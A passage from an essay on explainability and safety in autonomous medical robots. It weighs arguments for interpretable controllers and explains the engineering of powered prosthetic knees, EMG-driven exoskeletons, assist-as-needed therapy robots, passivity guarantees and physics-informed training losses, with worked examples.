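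A new surgical robot has little track record, so its developers would depend heavily on validation. But success in simulation is weak evidence of success on a real robot.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot solve the problem of opacity. By transparency they mean a separate algorithm that makes the opaque one's workings visible. A user who relies on its output has to ask whether this second algorithm is correct, which raises the same problem again. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanation, but it doesn't apply to a controller that people can follow directly, because there is no separate explainer to doubt. Later in the paper they accept transparency as one more indicator of reliability, so they are less opposed to it than their main argument suggests.

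They also hold that a reliable result justifies a doctor in believing it but does not by itself justify acting on it. Someone still has to weigh the options, the risks and what the patient wants. A doctor using a dosing program can do this before the patient receives anything. A surgeon can likewise review a robot's cutting plan before approving it, but cannot review each motor command. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously compelling, and defend opaque algorithms mainly as aids to a clinician. Much of the literature against explainability requirements is about such aids, so it does not defend opaque autonomous robots.

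Durán and Jongsma also compare opaque AI with MRI scanners, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding them. The comparison shows that a surgeon need not understand every part of a robot. But Premise 2 requires only that the people responsible for the robot understand it, and those people could be its engineers. Engineers understand how an MRI scanner forms an image, while in practice no one can follow how a large neural network produces its output.

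### The comparison with human surgeons

Human surgeons are opaque too. A surgeon who stops cutting because the tissue "looks wrong" may be unable to say what looked wrong, and any reason given afterwards may be a rationalisation. London describes clinical judgement as the output of a neural network in the clinician's head that others often cannot inspect. Durán and Jongsma similarly cite work that objects to holding AI to a higher standard of transparency than people. Fiazza and Fiorini, who favour interpretable robots, also see a double standard, in which regulators accept a physician's decisions by default but ask manufacturers to prove that a machine's decisions are safe, sometimes with a permitted error several orders of magnitude smaller. They say this encourages designers to hand decisions to the human even where the human cannot meaningfully check them.

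There are reasons to treat surgeons and robots controlled by neural networks differently. Colleagues can foresee many of a surgeon's mistakes because they have similar eyes, hands and limits, and know that fatigue or heavy bleeding makes errors more likely. A network may fail because of a reflection that no person would notice. An unsure surgeon can also ask for help, whereas a robot must be designed to do so. A fault in a software release can appear in every hospital that installs it, so it can harm more patients than one surgeon's bad habit.

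Other differences favour the robot. An engineer can rerun a network on altered recordings of an operation, which no one can do with a surgeon. Medical boards license surgeons largely on training, examinations and supervised practice, without inspecting their brains, and Fiazza and Fiorini expect the certification of highly autonomous robots to overlap with this process. The comparison weakens premise 2 as a universal rule, because opacity alone cannot disqualify a robot if it doesn't disqualify a surgeon. But a robot's failures are harder to predict from ordinary experience, so its makers need some other way to foresee them.

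### Why criticism of explanations is not enough

People on both sides of the debate largely agree with the second half of premise 3, that post-hoc explanation does not give the necessary understanding. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. According to a press summary, listed by MIT News, of research that Ghassemi co-wrote, the methods can describe broadly how a system works, but their explanations of individual decisions are unreliable or superficial. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Ghassemi instead recommends using explanations to audit systems and catch their flaws.

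Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that post-hoc explanations provide "ersatz understanding". Users believe they understand the model better, but the reasons they see may not be the ones that produced the output. Changing a few pixels of an image can yield a very different explanation, and experts may be unable to say why. Explanations can also confuse an accident investigation, because a modern system may contain several opaque components. In a surgical robot, one network might identify the tissue, another estimate its depth and another choose the movement. The investigator then has to combine partial explanations, each of which may be wrong. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still describes explanation methods as unstable, inconsistent and insufficiently tested in clinics.

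These criticisms do not show that developers should use interpretable models, because developers could instead keep the opaque model, drop the explanation and test thoroughly. Rudin recommends interpretable models, while Babic and colleagues mostly recommend testing and want regulators to require well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to a prescription drug, which a physician may trust because the FDA approved it and other experts use it, without knowing how the trials went. They would insist on interpretable models where fairness is at stake, as when a program decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) nevertheless groups them with Rudin as advocates of models that are interpretable by design, which shows how easily readers take criticism of explanations as support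 for interpretable models.

The choice between the two recommendations depends on premises 2 and 4. Someone who thinks trials can reveal a robot's failures well enough will accept everything Babic and colleagues say about explanations and still use an opaque robot, but anyone who expects trials to miss too many failures has a reason to prefer an interpretable design if it performs well enough.

The evidence against explanations is also weaker where engineers use them to look for faults. Rudin says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the X-ray network's use of the word "portable". Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use explanations to generate hypotheses to test. A method that is sometimes wrong can still be useful to an engineer who has months to check a suspicion, though probably not to a surgeon who has two seconds to decide whether to stop the robot.

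The first half of premise 3, that interpretable design gives people the understanding they need, has received less attention. As Narayan's experiment suggested, even a robot that follows a short rule can be hard to predict. An interpretable model makes understanding possible, but someone with the right training still has to study it.

### What interpretability might cost

London objects to premise 4 on the grounds that less accurate systems harm patients. A diagnostic test that misses more disease leads to avoidable illness and death, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out to answer this charge. One reply in this literature is that accurate outputs don't automatically make patients healthier, because clinicians may ignore or misread them. This reply is strongest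 for systems that advise someone and weaker for a robot that carries out its own decisions, since no clinician has to read and act on the output.

Blackman and Veerapen argue that an interpretability requirement can never improve the best performance available. Let $A$ be all the models that could do a task, $I$ the interpretable ones among them, and $Q(f)$ the performance of model $f$. Then

$$\max_{f \in I} Q(f) \le \max_{f \in A} Q(f)$$

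because every model in $I$ is also in $A$. This is correct, but it concerns the best model that could exist. Developers choose among the models they have managed to build, using imperfect data and a limited number of tests. They may end up with a better model if they can see what is wrong with it, as Rudin's team did with the electrical grid. The inequality also doesn't say how large the difference is. It could be zero for a knee and substantial for a robot that handles soft tissue. Even some advocates expect a cost in places. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, want medical models to be interpretable by design but acknowledge that simple scoring systems and rules may lack accuracy on complex data.

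Premise 4 allows some loss of performance as long as the gain in safety is at least as large. Suppose that in trials an opaque surgical robot injures 8 patients in every 1,000 and an interpretable one injures 10. Premise 4 then holds only if, in ordinary use, understanding the robot prevents at least 2 injuries per 1,000 patients that the trials did not reveal, perhaps because engineers find a fault before it hurts anyone. The trials can measure the extra injuries but not the prevented ones, because the failures that would cause those didn't occur in the trials. People can therefore accept the same trial results and still disagree about premise 4.

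### Consent and trust

Some people argue that robots should be interpretable because patients cannot consent to a treatment nobody can explain. Blackman and Veerapen report the standard reply that informed consent has never required knowing how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. Patients consent to drugs whose mechanism is unknown, and to treatment based on a diagnosis that doctors reached by ruling out other conditions. A patient considering robotic surgery reasonably wants to know how much the robot does by itself, how often it has injured people and who will supervise it. A hospital can answer these questions about an opaque robot if its makers have tested it properly.

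Opacity can still make conversations between physicians and patients worse. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) suggests that good explanations would help them exchange information and make informed choices. This benefit doesn't show that consent is impossible without interpretability. Some worries about patients' autonomy also have a different cause. Durán and Jongsma note that if a system offers only one treatment and the patient has no say, the problem is the lack of choice, which would remain even if everyone understood the algorithm.

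The argument from trust is that clinicians and patients will not depend on a robot they cannot understand. This claim about people's behaviour may be false. Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that the public trusts accurate AI systems more than understandable ones. People can also trust a dangerous robot because its explanations are persuasive, or avoid a safe one because it is unfamiliar. Low trust matters because it may stop patients from benefiting from a good robot, but it doesn't show that the robot is unsafe, so it cannot replace any of the four premises.

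### Which premises evidence can settle

Premise 1 is mainly a judgement about what risks hospitals may impose on patients. Evidence can show how many failures people foresee with a given robot, but not how many they should foresee. Someone who cares only about the total number of injuries could reject the premise and accept an unpredictable robot that injures fewer people. Defenders of the premise would reply that a hospital has to be able to account for the injuries it causes and prevent further ones.

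Premises 2 and 3 are mostly matters of fact. Researchers could build several versions of a knee controller that perform about equally well in routine tests, plant the same kinds of fault in each, and give them to different teams of engineers. One team would have an interpretable controller, another an opaque one with post-hoc explanations, and a third an opaque one with only test results and logs. If the team with only tests and logs predicted, caught and traced as many faults as the team with the interpretable controller, that would cast doubt on premise 2. If the team with post-hoc explanations did as well as the team with the interpretable controller, that would cast doubt on premise 3. The philosophical papers on both sides rely mainly on principles and examples, so they cannot show how large the differences between such teams would be.

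Premise 4 is partly factual. Researchers can compare performance in trials and use records kept over years to find failures the trials missed. But it takes a value judgment to weigh a known loss for today's patients against protection from rare failures later. The facts will also differ between robots, so an answer for a prosthetic knee would not settle the question for a robot that cuts soft tissue.

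## Controllers built on an explicit model of the body

Many prosthetic knees, exoskeletons and therapy robots compute their movements from equations that engineers wrote to describe how a joint should behave, how muscles produce force, or how much help a patient should get. If interpretable design gives people the understanding that the safety argument calls for, this should be easiest to see in these machines.

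### A powered knee, phase by phase

The usual scheme for a powered knee combines a finite-state machine with impedance control. The finite-state machine divides the stride into named phases and moves from one to the next when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. Within each phase, impedance control applies the familiar spring-and-damper law. With bending (flexion) counted as positive, this is

$$\tau = -k(\theta - \theta_0) - b\,\omega$$

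The sensors supply the angle $\theta$ and the bending speed $\omega$, while the stiffness $k$, rest angle $\theta_0$ and damping $b$ depend on the phase. A negative $\tau$ straightens the knee and a positive $\tau$ bends it.

Simon, Ingraham and colleagues (2014), in *Configuring a Powered Knee and Ankle Prosthesis for Transfemoral Amputees*, fitted an experimental leg with a motorised knee and ankle to six people who had lost a leg at or above the knee. For level walking they ended up with these knee settings:

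| Phase | Stiffness (newton-metres per degree) | Rest angle (degrees) | Damping (newton-metre-seconds per degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-stance | 3 | The angle at which the foot lands | 0.25 |
| Late stance | Falls from 3 to 0.4 | Rises from 0 to 50–70 | 0.05 |
| Swing, bending | 0.4 | 50–70 | 0.05 |
| Swing, straightening | 0.45–0.57 | 0 | 0.08–0.1 |

The knee is stiff while it carries the wearer's weight. When the foot leaves the ground, a soft spring bends the knee so that the toes clear the floor. In late stance, the settings change gradually from their stance values to their swing values as the load on the leg falls, so the wearer controls the pace of the change by shifting weight. Simon and colleagues think this gradual change also makes the exact timing of the switch less important.

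A simplified example shows how much depends on the phase. Suppose the knee is at 15 degrees and bending at 20 degrees a second, with a damping of 0.05 throughout. Stance uses a stiffness of 3 and a rest angle of 5 degrees, and swing uses 0.2 and 60 degrees:

$$\tau_{\text{stance}} = -3(15-5) - 0.05 \times 20 = -31$$

$$\tau_{\text{swing}} = -0.2(15-60) - 0.05 \times 20 = +8$$

In stance, the motor applies 31 newton-metres of torque to straighten the knee and support the leg. In swing, it applies 8 newton-metres to bend the knee further. If the controller wrongly detects swing while the wearer is standing on the leg, the knee gives way and the wearer can fall.

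An investigator can find the cause in the log, which might record an angle of 15 degrees, a load of 600 newtons on the shin, the phase "swing" and a torque of +8. The investigator can redo the calculation, confirm that the formula worked correctly, see that the phase was wrong, and then find the threshold that triggered the switch. Perhaps the load reading dipped for a moment as the wearer stepped on loose gravel. In that case, the engineers could require the load to stay low for several readings in a row before the phase switches. For this kind of failure, the design provides the tracing that premise 1 requires without a separate explanation tool.

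Before anyone wears the leg, an engineer can plot the torque for every angle and speed in each phase and list every permitted switch between phases. The knee motor that Simon and colleagues used could produce at most 90 newton-metres, so at a stiffness of 3 newton-metres per degree, the spring torque reaches the motor's limit 30 degrees from the rest angle. The engineer cannot tell from the equations how often real pavements will cause misleading sensor readings, or whether the wearer will stay upright.

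Conventional prosthetic knees without motors are easier to understand than powered ones, but a simple mechanism can still fail its user. In *The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis*, King, Eveld and colleagues (2026) report that people wearing conventional knees fell in 54% of laboratory stumbles, while able-bodied people fell in none of 190 similar stumbles. The paper suggests that poor support in stance and the lack of power at the knee may be among the reasons.

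### Switching between activities

Stairs and ramps need different settings from level ground, so the controller also has to identify the wearer's activity. *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses* describes the common two-layer arrangement, in which the upper layer recognises the activity and the lower layer runs the gait phases with the settings for that activity.

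A late or wrong choice of activity leads at best to poor assistance and at worst to a catastrophic loss of balance, according to the review *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*. In an experiment it cites, researchers imposed such errors on a powered leg. The effect on balance depended on the phase in which the error happened and on how much it changed the mechanical work the leg did.

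An engineer can get a good idea of which errors are dangerous from the settings. Simon and colleagues used the same settings for walking up a ramp as for level ground, so confusing those two does no harm in their leg. But for stair descent they set the knee's stance stiffness between 0.4 and 1.5, compared with 3 for walking. A leg that switched to stair descent on level ground would give the wearer at most half the usual stiffness.

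Many commercial devices leave the choice of activity to the wearer. According to the review, this is presumably because a clear manual switch is safer than an automatic guess. The wearer has to remember to switch before every staircase, which is the kind of burden to be weighed against safety under premise 4. Automatic recognition removes that burden, but if a neural network chooses the wrong activity, the log will show the error and not the reason for it.

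### The burden of tuning

Simon and colleagues' prosthetic leg had 140 control parameters. Of these, 120 were joint settings, with three for each of two joints in each of four phases of each of five activities. The other 20 were switching thresholds.

The team first tuned the leg by trial and error for three people who had worn it before. This took 6.5, 11 and 15.5 hours, with feedback from a prosthetist, a therapist and the wearer. About 85% of the values did not depend on the person, so the team kept these as a generic starting set. They also drew up tables that link each goal to the settings that affect it. For example, if the foot doesn't clear the ground, the clinician can change the knee's rest angle for the bending part of swing. With these aids, three people new to the leg needed 7, 15 and 16 changes, and tuning took 2.5 to 5 hours per person. Six people are too few to show how well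 the generic values would suit others.

An engineer can examine each of the 140 numbers, but predicting how a particular person will walk with all of them is much harder, because the settings interact and the right values change. In *Interactions Between Transfemoral Amputees and a Powered Knee Prosthesis During Load Carriage*, an expert tuned a knee twice for each wearer, once with a load and once without. For one phase of stance, the loaded settings were on average 9% stiffer, with a rest angle 29% higher. People also change how they walk as they get used to a device. *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis* notes that prosthetists are not trained as engineers, and that the engineers who design these legs often lack the clinical background to fit them.

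Össur's Power Knee gives the prosthetist only four settings: the knee angle at the start of stance, how far the knee bends in stance, how readily swing begins, and the greatest bend in swing. Each corresponds to something the prosthetist can see in the wearer's walk. The underlying controller is proprietary, and Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026) treated it as a black box in *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, even though two of them work for Össur. A device can therefore be easy for a clinician to adjust without being interpretable to them. By contrast, *Design and clinical implementation of an open-source bionic leg* describes its control law in full. The law is the same spring-and-damper formula, with four phases for each activity.

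Liu and colleagues automated the choice of the four settings. After every six strides, their algorithm compares the knee's largest and smallest angles with a target and changes each setting by at most 15% of its range. They trained it on 150 adjustments made while one non-disabled man walked on a treadmill. Three other non-disabled men then wore the knee on an adapter and walked up and down a 5-metre path. In all four trials, the knee reached its target within 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking. One man stumbled in both of his trials, but no one fell, and the algorithm recovered at the next adjustment. The trials show that the algorithm can bring the knee to its target angles, but not that the targets were good or that the method works for someone with an amputation.

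This learned component is fairly easy to supervise, because it changes four familiar settings slowly and a prosthetist can read them before the wearer goes home. *A Semantic-Aware Framework for Safe and Intent-Integrative Assistance in Upper-Limb Exoskeletons* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents an arm exoskeleton in which a language model reads a description of the task, judges such things as whether the object is dangerous or needs gentle handling, and configures an impedance controller to suit. This choice is harder to check because, although anyone can inspect the resulting settings, the reason for them lies inside the language model.

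### From muscle signals to assistance

The knee's spring imitates how a joint behaves from the outside. A musculoskeletal controller instead calculates what the wearer's own muscles are doing and adds to it. Durandau, Farina and colleagues (2019), in *Voluntary control of wearable robotic exoskeletons by patients with paresis*, built one for people whose legs are weak after a stroke or spinal cord injury. It works in five steps, shown here with illustrative numbers for one muscle:

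1. **Muscle signals.** Electrodes on the skin record the electrical activity of eight leg muscles (electromyography, or EMG). Software smooths each signal and expresses it as a fraction $u$ of the person's maximum. Suppose $u$ is 0.3.
2. **Activation.** A muscle's response is delayed and is not proportional to the signal. After a filter that accounts for the delay, a curve with shape factor $A$ gives the activation, $a = (e^{Au}-1)/(e^{A}-1)$. If $A$ is −2, a signal of 0.3 gives an activation of 0.52.
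3. **Muscle force.** The force depends on activation, on the muscle's length and speed, and on its maximum force: $F = [a\,f(l)\,f(v) + f_p(l)]\,F_{\max}\cos\phi$. Here $f(l)$ and $f(v)$ are the effects of length and speed, $f_p(l)$ is the pull of the stretched muscle itself, and $\phi$ is the angle of its fibres. If $F_{\max}$ is 2,000 newtons, $f(l)$ is 0.9 and the other effects are negligible, the muscle pulls with about 940 newtons.
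4. **Joint moment.** The model multiplies each muscle's force by its distance from the centre of the joint and adds up the results. At 4 centimetres, this muscle contributes about 38 newton-metres.
5. **Assistance.** The exoskeleton's motor adds a fixed fraction of the total, called the gain. If this were the only muscle, a gain of 0.3 would produce about 11 newton-metres of help.

The calculation took 7 milliseconds on average. Durandau and colleagues put the delay between a muscle's electrical signal and its force at roughly 30 to 80 milliseconds, so the command can be ready before the muscle pulls.

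Before use, an engineer can compare the model's joint moment with a measured one. During calibration, the person pushes against the locked exoskeleton while gauges measure the moment, and software adjusts the model's muscle parameters until its moment matches the measured one. This checks only the total for each joint, so errors in the estimates for individual muscles can cancel out. Twelve muscles in the model share eight signals. Durandau and colleagues say the fitted parameters still need checking against measurements in the body.

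The clinician mainly adjusts the gain. Durandau and colleagues set a low gain that each person could feel comfortably and a high one that gave about 50% more help. With the gain fixed, the same signals and joint angles always produce the same command, so an investigator can recompute the command from the log.

Four healthy people, two stroke patients and one person with an incomplete spinal cord injury tried the system while seated, moving the knee and ankle to follow a target on a screen. The patients who wore the exoskeleton missed the target by 5.5 degrees on average. According to the paper's abstract, more assistance always reduced muscle activity, but the results include exceptions. When participants moved both joints at once, the high gain cut one stroke patient's summed muscle activity from 0.69 to 0.36. For the person with the spinal injury it barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.89, and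 for one healthy participant it rose from 0.64 to 0.84. Being able to calculate exactly what the motor would do did not let the researchers reliably predict how the person would respond.

More help can also make the whole system unstable. Costanzi, Dimo and colleagues (2026), in *Myoelectric Control for Upper-Limb Exoskeletons*, reviewed arm exoskeletons that run on muscle signals. If the robot adds $\beta$ newton-metres for each one the wearer produces, its share of the total is

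$$\eta = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}$$

Studies have reported instability or worse performance once this share exceeds about 50 to 60%, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1 to 1.5. Costanzi and colleagues found no established method for choosing the amount of help, and designers often set it by trial and error. An accurate estimate of the wearer's effort does not prevent the instability, which comes from amplifying the estimate.

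The review also reports calibration times, which range from 20 minutes for simple models to 25.8 hours for a demanding one, although newer optimisation methods have been up to 26 times faster than an established tool. In one comparison, an ordinary nonlinear regression estimated joint torque more accurately than a musculoskeletal model and needed little calibration. The main practical argument for the musculoskeletal model is that it can carry over better to loads and conditions outside the calibration data, because it includes the mechanics that produce the force. This matters for foreseeing failures, where premise 2 is strongest.

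### Assist-as-needed control

A therapy robot should leave the patient as much of the work as possible. If it simply moves the arm along the correct path, the movement looks perfect and the patient may learn little. In assist-as-needed control, the robot helps only as far as the patient's performance requires. One version surrounds the correct path with a virtual channel, as *Fuzzy Adaptive Passive Control Strategy Design for Upper-Limb End-Effector Rehabilitation Robot* describes. Inside the channel the robot gives no help, and outside it a force pushes the hand back. In a simple form,

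$$F = K \max(0,\ |e| - w)$$

where $e$ is the hand's distance from the path, $w$ the half-width of the channel and $K$ the stiffness of its walls. If $w$ is 2 centimetres and $K$ is 200 newtons per metre, a hand 1 centimetre off the path gets no help and a hand 5 centimetres off gets a push of 6 newtons.

An engineer can calculate the largest push the robot will give for any error before a patient uses it. A therapist can change the path, the width and the stiffness, and see the effect of each. In gait training with the LOPES, a robot that guides the legs on a treadmill, the therapist worked alongside a dedicated operator, according to *The effect of impedance-controlled robotic gait training on walking ability and quality*. Fricke, Bayón and colleagues (2020) note in *Automatic versus manual tuning of robot-assisted gait training* that manual tuning can be slow and make results depend on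 subjective decisions. Many robots therefore adjust the help automatically, giving less after a success and more after a failure.

A well-known side effect of automatic help is "slacking", which Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, describes as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the movement error is small. If a therapist raises the channel's stiffness to 1,000 newtons per metre, the robot supplies the same 6 newtons when the hand is only 0.6 centimetres past the edge. The screen then shows a nearly correct movement even if the patient has stopped trying. *Evaluation of upper extremity robot-assistances in subacute and chronic stroke subjects* reports signs of slacking in a ball-catching game, where the measured forces suggested that most stroke patients let the robot make the movement for them.

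Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One tested an early version of the Lokomat that did not actively address slacking, and in the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive. Both results fit the idea that recovery requires effort, though two trials cannot rule out other causes. Robots that demand effort are not necessarily better than conventional therapy. *Patient performance assessment methods for upper extremity rehabilitation in assist-as-needed therapy strategies* describes a trial in which 12 stroke patients trained in a virtual force channel and 12 had the same amount of conventional training. Both groups improved significantly.

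Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, argue that conventional controllers conceal slacking because they have a single gain tied to the error. When the patient does less, the robot does more and the error stays small. Their controller has two gains:

$$m\ddot{x} + d\dot{x} = A\,F_{\text{robot}} + B\,F_{\text{patient}}$$

Here $m$ and $d$ are a virtual mass and damping, and $x$ is the position of the hand. $A$ scales the robot's corrective force and $B$ scales the patient's push, each between 0 and 1. Every 10 milliseconds the controller sets both values to balance accuracy against unnecessary help. Kim and colleagues fed three controllers the same artificial signal, in which the patient's useful push dropped to 45%. The calculated share of human contribution was 0.28 with the two-gain controller and 0.60 and 0.54 with two conventional ones,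 so the two-gain controller made the drop in effort easier to see. Because the effort was artificial, the test doesn't show whether real patients would try harder.

All three controllers consisted of explicit equations that an engineer could follow, but two of them obscured the patient's effort, which is what a therapist most needs to know, because they had no separate variable for it. This limits the first half of premise 3, since an interpretable model can show people only the quantities its designers included.

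### Passivity

A robot that is steady by itself can start to shake when someone straps it to a leg. *A hybrid model-based evolutionary optimization with passive boundaries for physical human-robot interaction* (2022) explains that two systems can each be stable alone and unstable together, but that two passive systems remain stable when connected. A device is passive if it never gives out more energy than it originally stored plus what it has since received. With $S$ for the stored energy and $P$ for the power flowing in from outside, the condition is

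$$S(t_1) - S(t_0) \le \int_{t_0}^{t_1} P\,dt$$

A passivity proof holds for any passive partner, whatever its specific dynamics (*Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). This is useful because engineers don't have to know how stiff or heavy a patient's arm is. For a particular machine, the proof sets limits on design values. *Design of a series visco-elastic actuator for multi-purpose rehabilitation haptic device*, for example, derives the highest control gain and the highest virtual stiffness that its device may use.

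A spring and damper with constant positive settings are passive. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) shows that changing the settings during use can break this passivity, because stiffening a stretched spring adds energy to it. If a knee is 10 degrees from its rest angle and the controller raises the stiffness from 0.2 to 3 newton-metres per degree, the energy in the virtual spring rises from about 0.2 to 2.6 joules. The motor can then release the extra energy into the leg. The paper's remedy is to limit either how fast the stiffness may rise or how far the spring may stretch.

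Another remedy is an energy tank, a running total of energy kept in software. The controller adds the energy that the damping absorbs and subtracts the energy it uses to stiffen the spring. When the tank is empty, the controller has to limit the stiffness. In one test in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* (2026), a tank ran out after about 15 seconds and the controller reduced the stiffness below the intended level. If a patient were leaning on the robot at that moment, the loss of support could be dangerous. The paper proposes a method that needs no tank and instead adjusts the robot's virtual inertia.

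A proof of passivity does not require anyone to understand how a command was produced. *ATP* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) calculates the assistance for an arm exoskeleton by letting a learned controller move the muscles of a simulated arm. An energy tank limits what the motors deliver, whatever the learned controller outputs. The guarantee comes from this explicit accounting of energy, which could also be placed around a more opaque controller, much like the safety filters used on other robots. Someone who rejects premise 2 can therefore use passivity as an example of safety without full understanding.

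The guarantee assumes that the human partner is passive. *Variable Admittance Control of a Hand Exoskeleton for Virtual Reality-Based Rehabilitation Tasks* objects that a limb with working muscles can hardly be considered passive, although it cites a proof that stability survives if the limb is not too stiff. The condition on the robot can also be stricter than necessary. *Upper-limb Geometric MyoPassivity Map for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that designers often ignore how much energy the human arm can absorb, so they add more damping than the person needs. A powered leg has to add energy to lift its wearer up a stair, so engineers can limit the added energy but cannot require it to be zero.

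Passivity also does not prevent the fall in the knee example. With its swing settings held constant, the knee acts as a soft spring with a damper, which is passive. If the wearer is standing on it, the falling body supplies the energy that bends the knee. The passivity proof rules out oscillations and sudden bursts of energy from the motor but does not show that the controller has chosen the right phase.

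### Models of healthy bodies

The numbers in these equations often come from people without the impairment. The newer LOPES II pulls a patient's legs toward reference paths based on healthy elderly walkers, as *Effects of selectively assisting impaired subtasks of walking in chronic stroke survivors* describes. A stroke survivor may walk safely in a different way, for example by swinging a stiff leg outward, but the robot treats the difference as an error and corrects it.

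Simon and colleagues based their prosthetic leg's ankle stiffness on measurements of able-bodied people, scaled by body weight, and did not have to tune it in stance for walking or ramps. At the knee, however, the able-bodied pattern worked less well. Able-bodied people bend the knee slightly as they put weight on it, but most of the participants were used to locking their prosthetic knee straight. When the team programmed the bend in early tests, users fought the motor to keep the knee extended. The team left the bend out, but noted that more therapy might have taught people to use it. Because the bend was an explicit setting, they could find and remove it without disturbing the rest of the controller.

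Muscle models have a similar problem. Durandau and colleagues began with a generic skeleton and muscles from the literature, adjusted them to each patient, and restricted some movements because the patients' muscles were stiffer than those of healthy people. Costanzi and colleagues add that the delay between signal and force may be longer after an injury and differ between sides of the body. Force also takes time to fade after the signal stops, particularly in a tired muscle. A controller that doesn't account for this can stop assisting while the patient is still pushing. Learned estimators of joint moment also need evidence from patients. *Towards Data-Driven Adaptive Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-stroke Gait* (2025) evaluated one on treadmill data from only four people who had had a stroke.

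## How knowledge of the body constrains learned controllers

Engineers who write a controller by hand put their knowledge of the body into its equations, but a neural network starts without that knowledge. If its training data contain few examples of standing still, for instance, it may estimate that the wearer's leg muscles are straining when they are almost at rest. Developers try to prevent such errors by using domain knowledge, the established facts of medicine, anatomy and physics, to restrict what the network can learn.

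### Where the knowledge enters

The designer of a learned controller for a knee exoskeleton can build in knowledge of the body through the simulator. If the network is trained on a simulated person whose bones and muscles obey realistic mechanics, its training data contain only movements that those mechanics allow. The designer can also have the network predict the biological joint moment instead of a motor command. This moment is the turning force that the wearer's own muscles and tissues produce at the knee, and a short written rule can convert it into a command.

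The designer can also add a penalty during training, so that the network scores worse whenever it breaks a known rule. Finally, the designer can build the knowledge into the structure of the model. Durandau and colleagues did this with their muscle equations, fitting only the parameters to each person.

Knowledge of the body that is built into a controller's structure constrains the controller every time it runs, whereas knowledge supplied through a simulator or a penalty acts only during training. A network that rarely broke a rule in training can still break it when used on a patient, unless a separate component limits its commands.

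### A physics-informed loss

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are, and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. A physics-informed loss also counts violations of a physical law. For a network that estimates the knee moment, it could be

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat\tau_i-\tau_i)^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j^2$$

The first term compares the network's estimate $\hat\tau$ with the moment $\tau$ that a laboratory measured, averaged over $N$ samples. In the second term, $r$ is the amount by which the estimate fails to satisfy the equation of motion, averaged over $M$ samples. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the physics counts relative to the data. For the lower leg of a seated person, whose foot is off the floor,

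$$r = \hat\tau + \tau_{\text{motor}} - m g l \sin\varphi - I\alpha$$

where $\tau_{\text{motor}}$ is the exoskeleton's torque, $m$ the mass of the lower leg and foot, $g$ the acceleration of gravity, $l$ the distance from the knee to their centre of mass, $\varphi$ the angle from vertical, $I$ the moment of inertia and $\alpha$ the angular acceleration. Suppose the leg weighs 4 kilograms, its centre of mass is 25 centimetres from the knee, and the person holds it still and horizontal. Gravity then pulls it down with 9.8 newton-metres. If the motor supplies 3, the muscles must be supplying 6.8. A network that estimates 10 is off by 3.2, and the loss goes up even if nobody measured the true moment.

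Developers can therefore apply the second term to movements recorded outside a laboratory, but the term is only as accurate as the values of $m$, $l$ and $I$. The network learns from the data alone when $\lambda$ is zero, while a very large $\lambda$ makes it follow the equation even where the measurements contradict it.

You and Zhou (2026), in *Exoskeleton Control through Learning to Reduce Biological Joint Moments in Simulations*, train a hip and knee controller on a simpler loss that also has two terms:

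$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tau_d-\tau_{\text{exo}}\rVert^2 + 0.01\,\lVert\tau_{\text{exo}}\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\tau_d$ is the biological moment of a simulated person and $\tau_{\text{exo}}$ is the assistance, both scaled to the motor's maximum. The second term encodes a preference for gentle assistance rather than a law of physics. It has little effect, since the loss is smallest at $\tau_{\text{exo}} = \tau_d/1.01$, about 1% below the target. Nearly all the domain knowledge is in the target, which comes from the simulated body.

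### Two starting points from 2024

In *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation*, published in *Nature*, Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues (2024) trained a network to estimate the wearer's hip and knee moments. Engineers cannot calculate these directly from worn sensors, which are noisy and miss part of the force between the foot and the ground. They can calculate them in a laboratory, using cameras that track the body and floor plates that measure force. Fifteen healthy people wore the exoskeleton in the laboratory and did 28 activities, including walking, lunging and tug of war. The network was trained on 19 of these activities to reproduce the laboratory's moments from the exoskeleton's own sensors. After level walking, the most useful training data were static standing poses, from which the network learned that standing upright takes almost no moment.

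A short rule turns the network's estimates into motor commands. The hip motor supplies 20% of the estimated hip moment after a delay of 100 milliseconds, the knee motor supplies 15% of the estimated knee moment after 50 milliseconds, and a filter smooths the result. If the network estimates 60 newton-metres at the hip, the hip motor supplies 12 newton-metres 100 milliseconds later.

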